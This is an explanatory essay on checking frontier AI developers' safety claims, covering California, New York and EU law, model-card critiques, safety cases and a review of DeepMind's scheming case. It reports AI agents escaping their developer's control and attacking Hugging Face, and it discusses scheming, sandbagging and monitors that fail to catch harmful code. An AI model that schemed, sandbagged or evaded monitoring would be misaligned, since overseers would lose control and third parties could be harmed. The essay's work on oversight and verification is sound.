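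A separate clause addresses truthfulness by banning developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California Legislature analysis puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which also applies to a large developer that fails to follow its framework.

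The six pages on biological risk in the earlier example would meet the duty to publish. The statement in them that experts had assessed the new model would be false, because the experts were given an earlier version. But the people who wrote the report would have a defence if they didn't know this and had made reasonable enquiries.

Legislators had considered a stronger bill. According to another California Legislature analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 (Illinois has since passed a similar requirement that starts in 2028). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and removed assessments of internally used models from public view, according to a California Assembly analysis. Summaries of those assessments now go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

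New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It requires a similar framework and transparency report, and has a similar ban on false statements. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

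New York differs from California mainly in who supervises. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance, and the department can write further rules. Large developers will pay for the office and must file a statement with it every two years listing their names, addresses, owners and contacts. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. Officials can check that a company has filed its statement without examining its models, but the department might use its rule-making power to ask for more, such as the logs behind a risk assessment.

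The European Union gives its regulator much more access. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *Article 91* of the act lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

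The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when it evaluates a model, to ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that could record the Commission's use of the model. When it appoints outside experts, it must take into account any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months.

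With that access, an official could answer all seven of the reviewer's questions about the biological assessment. But both articles use the word "may", so the regulator doesn't have to act. The table shows who has to ask each question under the three laws.

| Question | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | No reviewer has to ask | The new office | The AI Office may ask |
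| Has it the required parts? | No reviewer has to ask | The new office | The AI Office may ask |
| Is it consistent? | No reviewer has to ask | The office decides how closely to read | The AI Office may ask |
| Did the developer carry out the described procedure? | No reviewer has to ask, though the developer must follow its framework | The office monitors compliance, by methods it can choose | The AI Office may demand records |
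| Are the results accurate? | No reviewer has to ask, though false statements can bring a penalty | The office decides, and can penalise inaccurate information | The AI Office may run its own tests |
| Do the results support the claim? | No reviewer has to ask, though misleading statements can bring a penalty | The office decides | The AI Office may investigate |
| Is the claim enough for the decision? | The developer, by its own criteria | The developer, by its own criteria | The AI Office may investigate |

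Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that the AI Office enforces definitions that developers partly write. The office enforces mostly through a voluntary code of practice, which specifies where developers must disclose information but leaves them wide discretion over what is relevant and how much to justify. An official with full access to a model could confirm that it scored below the developer's threshold and still have no agreed basis for saying that the threshold was too high.

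### Whether published results support the claims

Zach Stein-Perlman's main complaint in his June 2025 AI Lab Watch essay was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave scores and a conclusion without explaining how the scores supported the conclusion. For example, OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It didn't say how it determined that they were still short of that point, or what result would have put them past it.

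OpenAI's claims about hacking had a similar gap. One reason it gave for saying its models lacked dangerous abilities was that they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level Capture the Flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of those challenges without using the internet. OpenAI never stated what success rate it would consider sufficient, though 70% may be safely below it.

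In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. It said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that Sonnet 4 did not reach the level of concern. To support its conclusion about Sonnet 4, Anthropic repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Opus 4. This is poor evidence, since a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests, but it mostly left them unexplained and didn't say which tests the conclusion depended on.

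One of those tests, a set of laboratory biology questions called LAB-Bench, shows why it helps to read a report alongside its predecessor. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that it considered its version of the test saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models, and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic said that the new models were below the test's threshold but didn't mention its earlier judgement, so someone who read only that report would have counted the test as passed.

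Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had previously scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same part. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between its two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but, according to Stein-Perlman, did not explain why.

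He calls his examples of bad testing cherry-picked, because too little is public for a systematic analysis. They show that serious underestimates happen but not how common they are. The complaint about missing explanations is better supported, because any reader can confirm it from the published text. The record was not uniformly bad. For instance, Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, although the company did not publish its thresholds.

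More recent reports have changed in some ways. According to Martino Lena, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal to attempt a dangerous task as a success, assuming the model could have done it. This makes the model look more dangerous, so it avoids one way testers underestimate a model. OpenAI disclosed this choice, but presented it as a technical detail rather than a judgement about which error is worse.

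In the same document, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become more difficult and less reliable. It released the model anyway, with the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A critic could use published scores to question a claim about biology tests, but nobody can judge from a model card whether a model is reliably well-intentioned. The admission about monitoring is valuable to readers, although it also shows that one way to verify the model's alignment has become weaker.

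### What a completeness score measures

One response to reports that lack detail is to list what a good report should contain and score developers against the list. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti used the STREAM reporting standard to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three settled the differences. They also invited the companies to dispute the results.

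Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly for at least one test in at least one of the three reports, and 8 of those were met fully. This count is generous because it combines the best parts of all three reports. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. For example, they did not include a sample question, full details of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, or concrete falsification conditions, which are results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how the tests would combine into a verdict. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set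 of results that would signal a much higher risk than expected, which they would not have to treat as binding.

Leaving human baselines out of a model report can hide important results. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, which the Gemini report had omitted, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the human scores on one test came from a harder version of it. The original chart showed only that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones.

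But a developer can also include an item and still leave readers with the wrong impression. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting in virology laboratories and correctly reported that the questions were multiple-choice, with one right answer each. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The organisation that made the test later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference the easier format had not shown. A reviewer checking whether OpenAI had described the format would have found nothing wrong.

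A completeness score therefore measures how much information a developer has given outsiders. A high score cannot show that the tests were good, that the numbers are right or that the model is safe, and a low score doesn't show the opposite. Rising scores would help outside critics, but a developer could raise its score by using the standard as a template, as Reed and colleagues recommend, without improving its tests.

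Counts of what company frameworks contain, such as METR's survey, have the same limit, and so would a scorecard based on SB 53's ten topics. A framework counts as covering thresholds whether it promises to stop a release at a stated level of risk or only to consider the matter carefully. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which campaigns on company safety commitments, gives an extreme example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The first draft framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, consisted largely of placeholders. A count of published frameworks in February 2025 could still have included it.

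### Two reviews of the same hiring audits

In an unusual case, two official reviewers examined the same documents under a New York City law about software that screens job applicants. The law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who must test whether the software has a disparate impact by race or sex. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner, Mayuga (2025), explained in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* that employers may not use the software unless it has had such an audit within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results.

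The department reviewed 32 of the posted audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which describes the Comptroller's December 2025 report. Since the documents were the same, the difference must have come from how the two groups read them.

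These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly the department's approval indicated that an audit was sound. If all 17 problems were real, each was in a different audit, and the department's one finding was among them, then the department passed all 15 sound audits and 16 of the 17 faulty ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / (16/17), or about 1.06, barely better than the 1.03 of the tick-box reviewer in the invented example. If the problems were in only five audits, the department would have passed four of those five, and the ratio would be 1.25.

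The Comptroller said the department missed problems because it had not followed its own procedures. It had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office. Working through a checklist properly might have caught more of the problems, which complicates the usual complaint about checklists.

The Comptroller's staff were also reviewing posted documents rather than testing the software again. Their 17 findings concern compliance with the law, and don't show how many of the 32 employers were using a biased tool. An audit could break the rules on what to publish even if the software was fair, or follow every rule while relying on bad data. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including the use of interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate.

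The department had relied on complaints to find violations, which also worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An applicant who suspected bias would have had to get through the helpline before the department could look at the audit.

### The argument for disclosure alone

Supporters of disclosure can reply that outsiders will check companies even if the law appoints nobody to do so. Once a company publishes a framework, journalists, researchers and rivals can compare its conduct with its commitments. The company will take care to make true statements because false ones can bring penalties and embarrassment. Lawmakers also don't have to write technical standards that may soon be out of date. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has defended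 SB 53 on this last ground.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which inspired SB 53, recommended an ethos of "trust but verify" and stated that transparency was insufficient without independent verification. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry this out, in which companies design and disclose their own practices and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify anything, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

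Both descriptions can be true, because officials may have the power to check a claim but no duty or routine for doing so. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the confidential summaries.

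Publishing a framework only partly commits a company to it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also choose which document to be bound by. According to Gallagher, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which was much thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and attached no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. She expects an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would find it compliant, because the document is so easy to satisfy.

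Vague wording can also weaken a commitment. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in hacking ability. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release. If OpenAI's reading was sincere and reasonable, the good-faith exemption would probably also protect any statement that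 it had complied.

Outsiders can check some claims, such as numerical limits, very well. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. The score alone doesn't show whether xAI had made the model more honest or had trained it with the threshold in mind.

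Outsiders find it harder to check what a company did in private. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance, so the Midas Project asked where they were. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. She may be right, but outsiders could not confirm this or see the further evaluations.

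The maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million per violation, is small for companies as large as Anthropic. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, so it earns $1 million in under half an hour. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding of dishonesty might hurt a company more than the fine. Still, the European maximum of 3% of turnover would be about $600 million for Anthropic.

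California's case against OpenAI is the largest test of the premise so far. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

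The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and that the company broke its own internal policies. The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate SB 53. A court has yet to decide these allegations, but they show that a company's safety statements can expose it to more than SB 53's penalties.

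The case gives less support to the idea that outsiders will catch false statements in time. The state acted after a cyberattack that, by its account, lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state says OpenAI learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. If so, OpenAI staff could have kept sincerely assuring the public that its testing was secure, and no reader would have known otherwise. The complaint states that OpenAI later admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says that even with subpoenas, the office received mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

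Even if all three premises held, a company that feared punishment for false statements might respond by claiming less, since vague statements are much harder to prove false. The Gujarat auditors had to report a number for each pollutant, and the threat of losing their right to practise still did not keep them honest. An AI developer has more freedom to choose what it will be precise about.

Strict commitments can also discourage honest reporting. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors did not. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet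 its safety thresholds. The change should ease the pressure on its evaluators, but it also leaves outsiders with one less promise to check the company's conduct against.

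## Safety cases and the arguments inside them

Critics of the 2025 model cards complained that developers published test scores and a conclusion without explaining how the scores led to the conclusion. A safety case must set out that explanation step by step, so a reviewer can look for the step that fails. Engineers have used the format for decades, and the British nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Some machines with safety cases still turned out to be dangerous.

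### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, and evidence is a record such as a set of test results. An argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, using a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

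Suppose a developer wants to let a model write changes to the company's own software. It decides that it can accept the risk if fewer than 1% of any harmful changes would reach the live system, and it writes this case (the numbers are invented):

- **Main claim:** Fewer than 1% of harmful changes written by the model will reach the live system.
- **Claim A:** An automated monitor stops 95% of harmful changes. The evidence is a test in which the monitor flagged 380 of 400 harmful changes that testers had planted.
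- **Claim B:** Human reviewers stop 90% of harmful changes. The evidence is a test in which they rejected 180 of 200.
- **Argument:** A harmful change has to get past both the monitor and a reviewer, so the share that reaches the live system is 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

Every required part is present, the test logs are genuine and the arithmetic is right. The mistake is in the decision to multiply those two numbers. The correct formula is

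P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the monitor missed)

The developer used the reviewers' miss rate for harmful changes in general. But the changes that get past the monitor are probably the subtle ones, and reviewers may read a change less carefully when they see that the monitor approved it. If reviewers catch only 40% of those changes, the share that gets past both is 5% × 60% = 3%, three times the limit.

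Engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater, because the argument fails if the doubt is justified. A reviewer could test it by showing the company's engineers the 20 changes that the monitor missed, with the monitor's approval attached, and counting how many they reject. A reviewer who only confirmed that each claim had evidence would pass the case. So would one who repeated both of the developer's tests and got the same results, because the doubt is not about whether those results are accurate.

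Some authors leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues describe a published framework for AI safety cases that gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A reader has to guess why the author thought the evidence was enough.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He summarised its findings for nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

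On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine reconnaissance mission over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. After it refuelled in the air, leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe in the lower fuselage and caught fire. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire extinguishing system. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

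For decades, the aircraft's original design and later modifications had left fuel at risk of touching pipes at 400 degrees. People came to treat the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as normal. The RAF then flew the ageing aircraft harder in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan and kept postponing its retirement, while the Ministry of Defence went through reorganisation and cuts. In Haddon-Cave's view, the safety case was the best opportunity to find the fatal risk.

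The original manufacturers wrote the whole Nimrod safety case, for several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave says they took four years, although he also dates the outsourcing to 2004–05. None of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had any part in it, and very few knew it existed. The handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The manufacturers had not closed off or properly mitigated 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They also had not dealt with the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel ran close to very hot pipes.

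A reviewer who knew nothing about aircraft could have objected to this document by counting the risks that were still open. Recognizing that one of those risks could kill everyone on board required more knowledge, which the people at Kinloss had. The sign-off was therefore poor even as a check of form. Many safety cases have no such visible gap, and approving them during a slide presentation would be no safer.

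### Audits that followed the paper

Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod safety case was a bad example of a common practice. He found that military safety cases were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some consultants had never visited the type of aircraft they were writing about. The format was so repetitive that in some firms secretaries had prepared the documents. He also found that auditors tended to look at the process rather than the substance. Such an auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod's manufacturers had listed the hazards and held a meeting to approve the result.

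Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence a few years earlier, at his inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Major Holden, a safety consultant and former railway inspector, told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. He thought some lacked the skill to do more. Others believed their whole job was to check whether a railway company was complying with its accepted safety case, so they seldom asked whether the case was adequate. Anthropic's yearly outside review focuses on procedural compliance, so it has the same limit by design, and somebody else has to ask whether the procedure is good enough.

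Another witness, an assistant chief inspector of railways, said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Senior executives told the inquiry they had been surprised by how much their own employees could contribute.

This is testimony from experienced people, and neither inquiry measured how often audits failed. Inquiries also follow disasters, so their evidence covers safety cases that missed something and rarely any that prevented an accident. Still, the railway witnesses described a different industry and different auditors, which makes it less likely that the problems were limited to the military.

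Haddon-Cave recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, who described seven traps for people who write safety cases. The last column below applies each trap to the invented case about software changes.

| Kelly's trap | What goes wrong | In the software example |
|---|---|---|
| The apologetic safety case | The authors explain away a known fault because a redesign would cost too much | The monitor can't read very long changes, "but the model rarely writes them" |
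| The document-centric view | The aim becomes to produce a document | The team stops work when every heading has text under it |
| The approximation to the truth | The authors ignore rough edges | They write that they have dealt with all the monitor's known weaknesses, and cite a log where several are still open |
| The prescriptive safety case | Routine detail takes the place of a convincing argument | Thirty pages explain how testers planted the changes, and none explains why 5% and 10% can be multiplied |
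| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the document again | The developer installs a new model and keeps quoting 0.5% |
| An imbalance of skills | The team includes people who can build a case but nobody who can challenge one | No reviewer knows enough about probability to question the multiplication |
| The illusion of pictures | An elaborate diagram makes people overconfident | A coloured chart connects every claim to its evidence |

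Kelly called the document-centric view of safety cases the biggest trap. He also warned about pictures, even though he had worked on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents safety arguments as diagrams. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and warned his audience that complexity can be falsely comforting.

Despite all this, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them. He wanted a single short case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register and kept up to date for as long as the aircraft flew. The armed services and their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He also wanted to call it a "risk case", as a reminder that its purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry has since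 reviewed and rejected risk cases.

AI developers write their own safety cases, but this does not always satisfy the recommendation to bring the work in-house. The company that built the Nimrod also wrote its safety case, and Haddon-Cave objected that the operators had no part in it. When a developer uses a model inside the company, it is both manufacturer and operator, and the engineers who work with the model every day can help to write the case. If the developer sells the model to a hospital, it is in much the same position as the Nimrod's manufacturer, because the people who know how the model is used are on the hospital's staff.

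### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind didn't try to prove that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had good goals. It argued that the model could not do severe harm from inside the company even if its goals were bad:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth, at the level of the most capable humans, and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is running in.
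2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't cause severe harm.

The argument is that a model needs both stealth and awareness to do severe harm, that this model does not have both, and so that it cannot do severe harm. The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the two premises. The first premise is especially important because, if a model could do severe harm without much stealth, DeepMind's tests of stealth would no longer help and the conclusion would depend entirely on the tests of awareness.

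*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first studied safety case methods, and then each read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid simply adopting a colleague's opinion. Next they worked out what the case covered, checked its structure and logic, and drew up their own model of the system DeepMind described. They also brainstormed ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm and developed four of them in detail. Some members then examined the evidence while others looked for counter-examples. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case.

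The reviewers called the tests thoughtful and found DeepMind's reasoning more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. But they had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. It had not defined severe harm, so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It had not made clear whether the "AI model" included tools and long-term memory. Nor had it explained whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Android, Search and Gmail.

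Some of these complaints are about form. A developer could answer several of them by adding definitions, without making its model safer or its tests better. But the missing definitions also affect substance, because nobody can test a claim about severe harm in a deployment without knowing which harms and which deployment the claim covers.

The team then looked for counter-examples to the first step of the argument. DeepMind had supported it partly with the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers offered two cases in which ordinary oversight had failed:

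- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

At both companies, a single bad change got through the normal controls without any stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, since $460 million is less than half of their own threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike easily exceeds it. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument is about a model that intends harm and has to hide it. That reply would narrow the claim about humans, but it wouldn't justify the inference. If an honest mistake can get through a company's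 controls and cause billions of dollars in damage, a model might do the same with a change that looks like an honest mistake, which may take much less skill than deceiving its overseers for months.

The reviewers also checked the evidence for the claim about humans, which DeepMind had labelled "threat modelling and examples". They found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company. Barrett and colleagues describe this as an intuitive analogy. DeepMind discussed three informal threat models elsewhere in the paper, covering sabotage of code, research and decisions, but these don't establish that human employees can't cause severe harm. A reviewer who only checked that every claim in the diagram had evidence would have accepted the label without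 reading what it referred to.

The evidence for situational awareness had a similar problem. DeepMind labelled it "expert consensus" and cited two papers to show that a model needs at least basic awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers read the papers and judged that they supported, at most, the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

### What the tests supported

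The second step of the argument was that Gemini lacked at least one of the two abilities. For this step, the reviewers considered the likelihood ratio of DeepMind's test results. They used five verbal grades instead of publishing numbers because the estimates would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reviewers' grade for the evidence |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
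| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviours that DeepMind tested | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |

DeepMind's safety argument requires one of the two claims about deployment to be true, and the evidence for both was weak. Weak confirmation still slightly supports DeepMind's argument. For example, with an invented likelihood ratio of 1.5, a reader who was 80% confident that the model lacked an ability would become about 86% confident. The two reviewers who did the grading found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the grades themselves directly useful.

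The first of the three counter-cases concerns these tests. The reviewers argue that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, that its tests of awareness were narrow, and that its tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. They add that tests of behaviour alone can't give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision about a system whose inner workings nobody understands. That last objection would apply to any developer that relied on such tests, however well it ran them, so it is a weaker criticism of DeepMind in particular than the others.

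The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind compared its model to an employee under supervision but did not say what that supervision would involve. A model can work much faster than an employee and produce more than people can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. The people checking its work may also be tired, short of time or too ready to trust a machine. The invented reviewers who skimmed whatever the monitor had approved had the same weakness.

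In the third counter-case, the team argues that testing the finished product is never enough for a system that could cause severe harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation designs, builds and manages its products. DeepMind had provided none in this case.

Each of the three counter-cases is an argument that DeepMind relied on something without justification. They do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers did not estimate how likely it was to cause harm.

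The review has other limits. The team had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. METR had more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports. If DeepMind had a hazard log or a fuller risk assessment, the reviewers did not see it. None of the steps the reviewers list involved rerunning the tests, although DeepMind had published them.

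The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If the paper was only research, it is unfair to fault it for lacking the supporting documents of an aircraft safety case, though the gap behind "threat modelling" is a flaw in either kind of paper.

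It is also hard to judge how much the elaborate method added. Many of the reviewers' eventual findings were already among the doubts in their combined notes from a first reading of the paper. The reviewers with the most experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted the most. The notes also included some good points that the later work never developed, such as the possibility that a model is partly capable of scheming. A shorter review, in which six experts each spent two days reading, might therefore have found many of the same problems. It would have been less able to show that the doubts were justified, since it took research to find out what the cited papers supported.

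Speed may be the greatest practical difficulty. DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, and a single round of review took three months. Six people working full time could in theory do four person-months of work in about three weeks, but a serious review would probably need several rounds of questions and answers. Developers are also trying to make their models better at planning and at understanding their circumstances, because customers want those abilities. The reviewers note that these improvements could undermine the case before the next one is written.

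### Whether the format helps

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" because it encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that he would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has a similar concern about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what you already believe. She advises reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues adopted that attitude for their review.

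The software example shows how the bias could work without dishonesty. A team that wants to establish the main claim will test the monitor and the human reviewers, get two good results and multiply them. It has no particular reason to test the reviewers on the 20 changes that the monitor missed, although a team trying to get a harmful change into the live system would probably start with those.

Defenders of the format answer that it makes hidden assumptions visible. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out the argument can expose flaws in the reasoning and gaps in the evidence. The review of DeepMind's case supports them. When AI Lab Watch criticised OpenAI's biology results, it could say only that the company had not explained its conclusion. Because DeepMind had explained its conclusion, the reviewers could identify the claim about human employees as a weak point and find a counter-example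 that exceeded their threshold.

The same review also supports the critics. The DeepMind paper's diagram has a space for evidence, and the label there describes more than the paper contains. DeepMind's researchers might have hesitated to write in plain prose that formal threat modelling had shown that employees can't cause severe harm. Readers who follow the diagram's link to the evidence can find such a gap more easily than they could in prose, but other readers are more likely to miss it. The format therefore seems most useful when a competent reviewer is trying to break the argument. It may do harm when there is no such reviewer, and the Nimrod's completed safety case had none.

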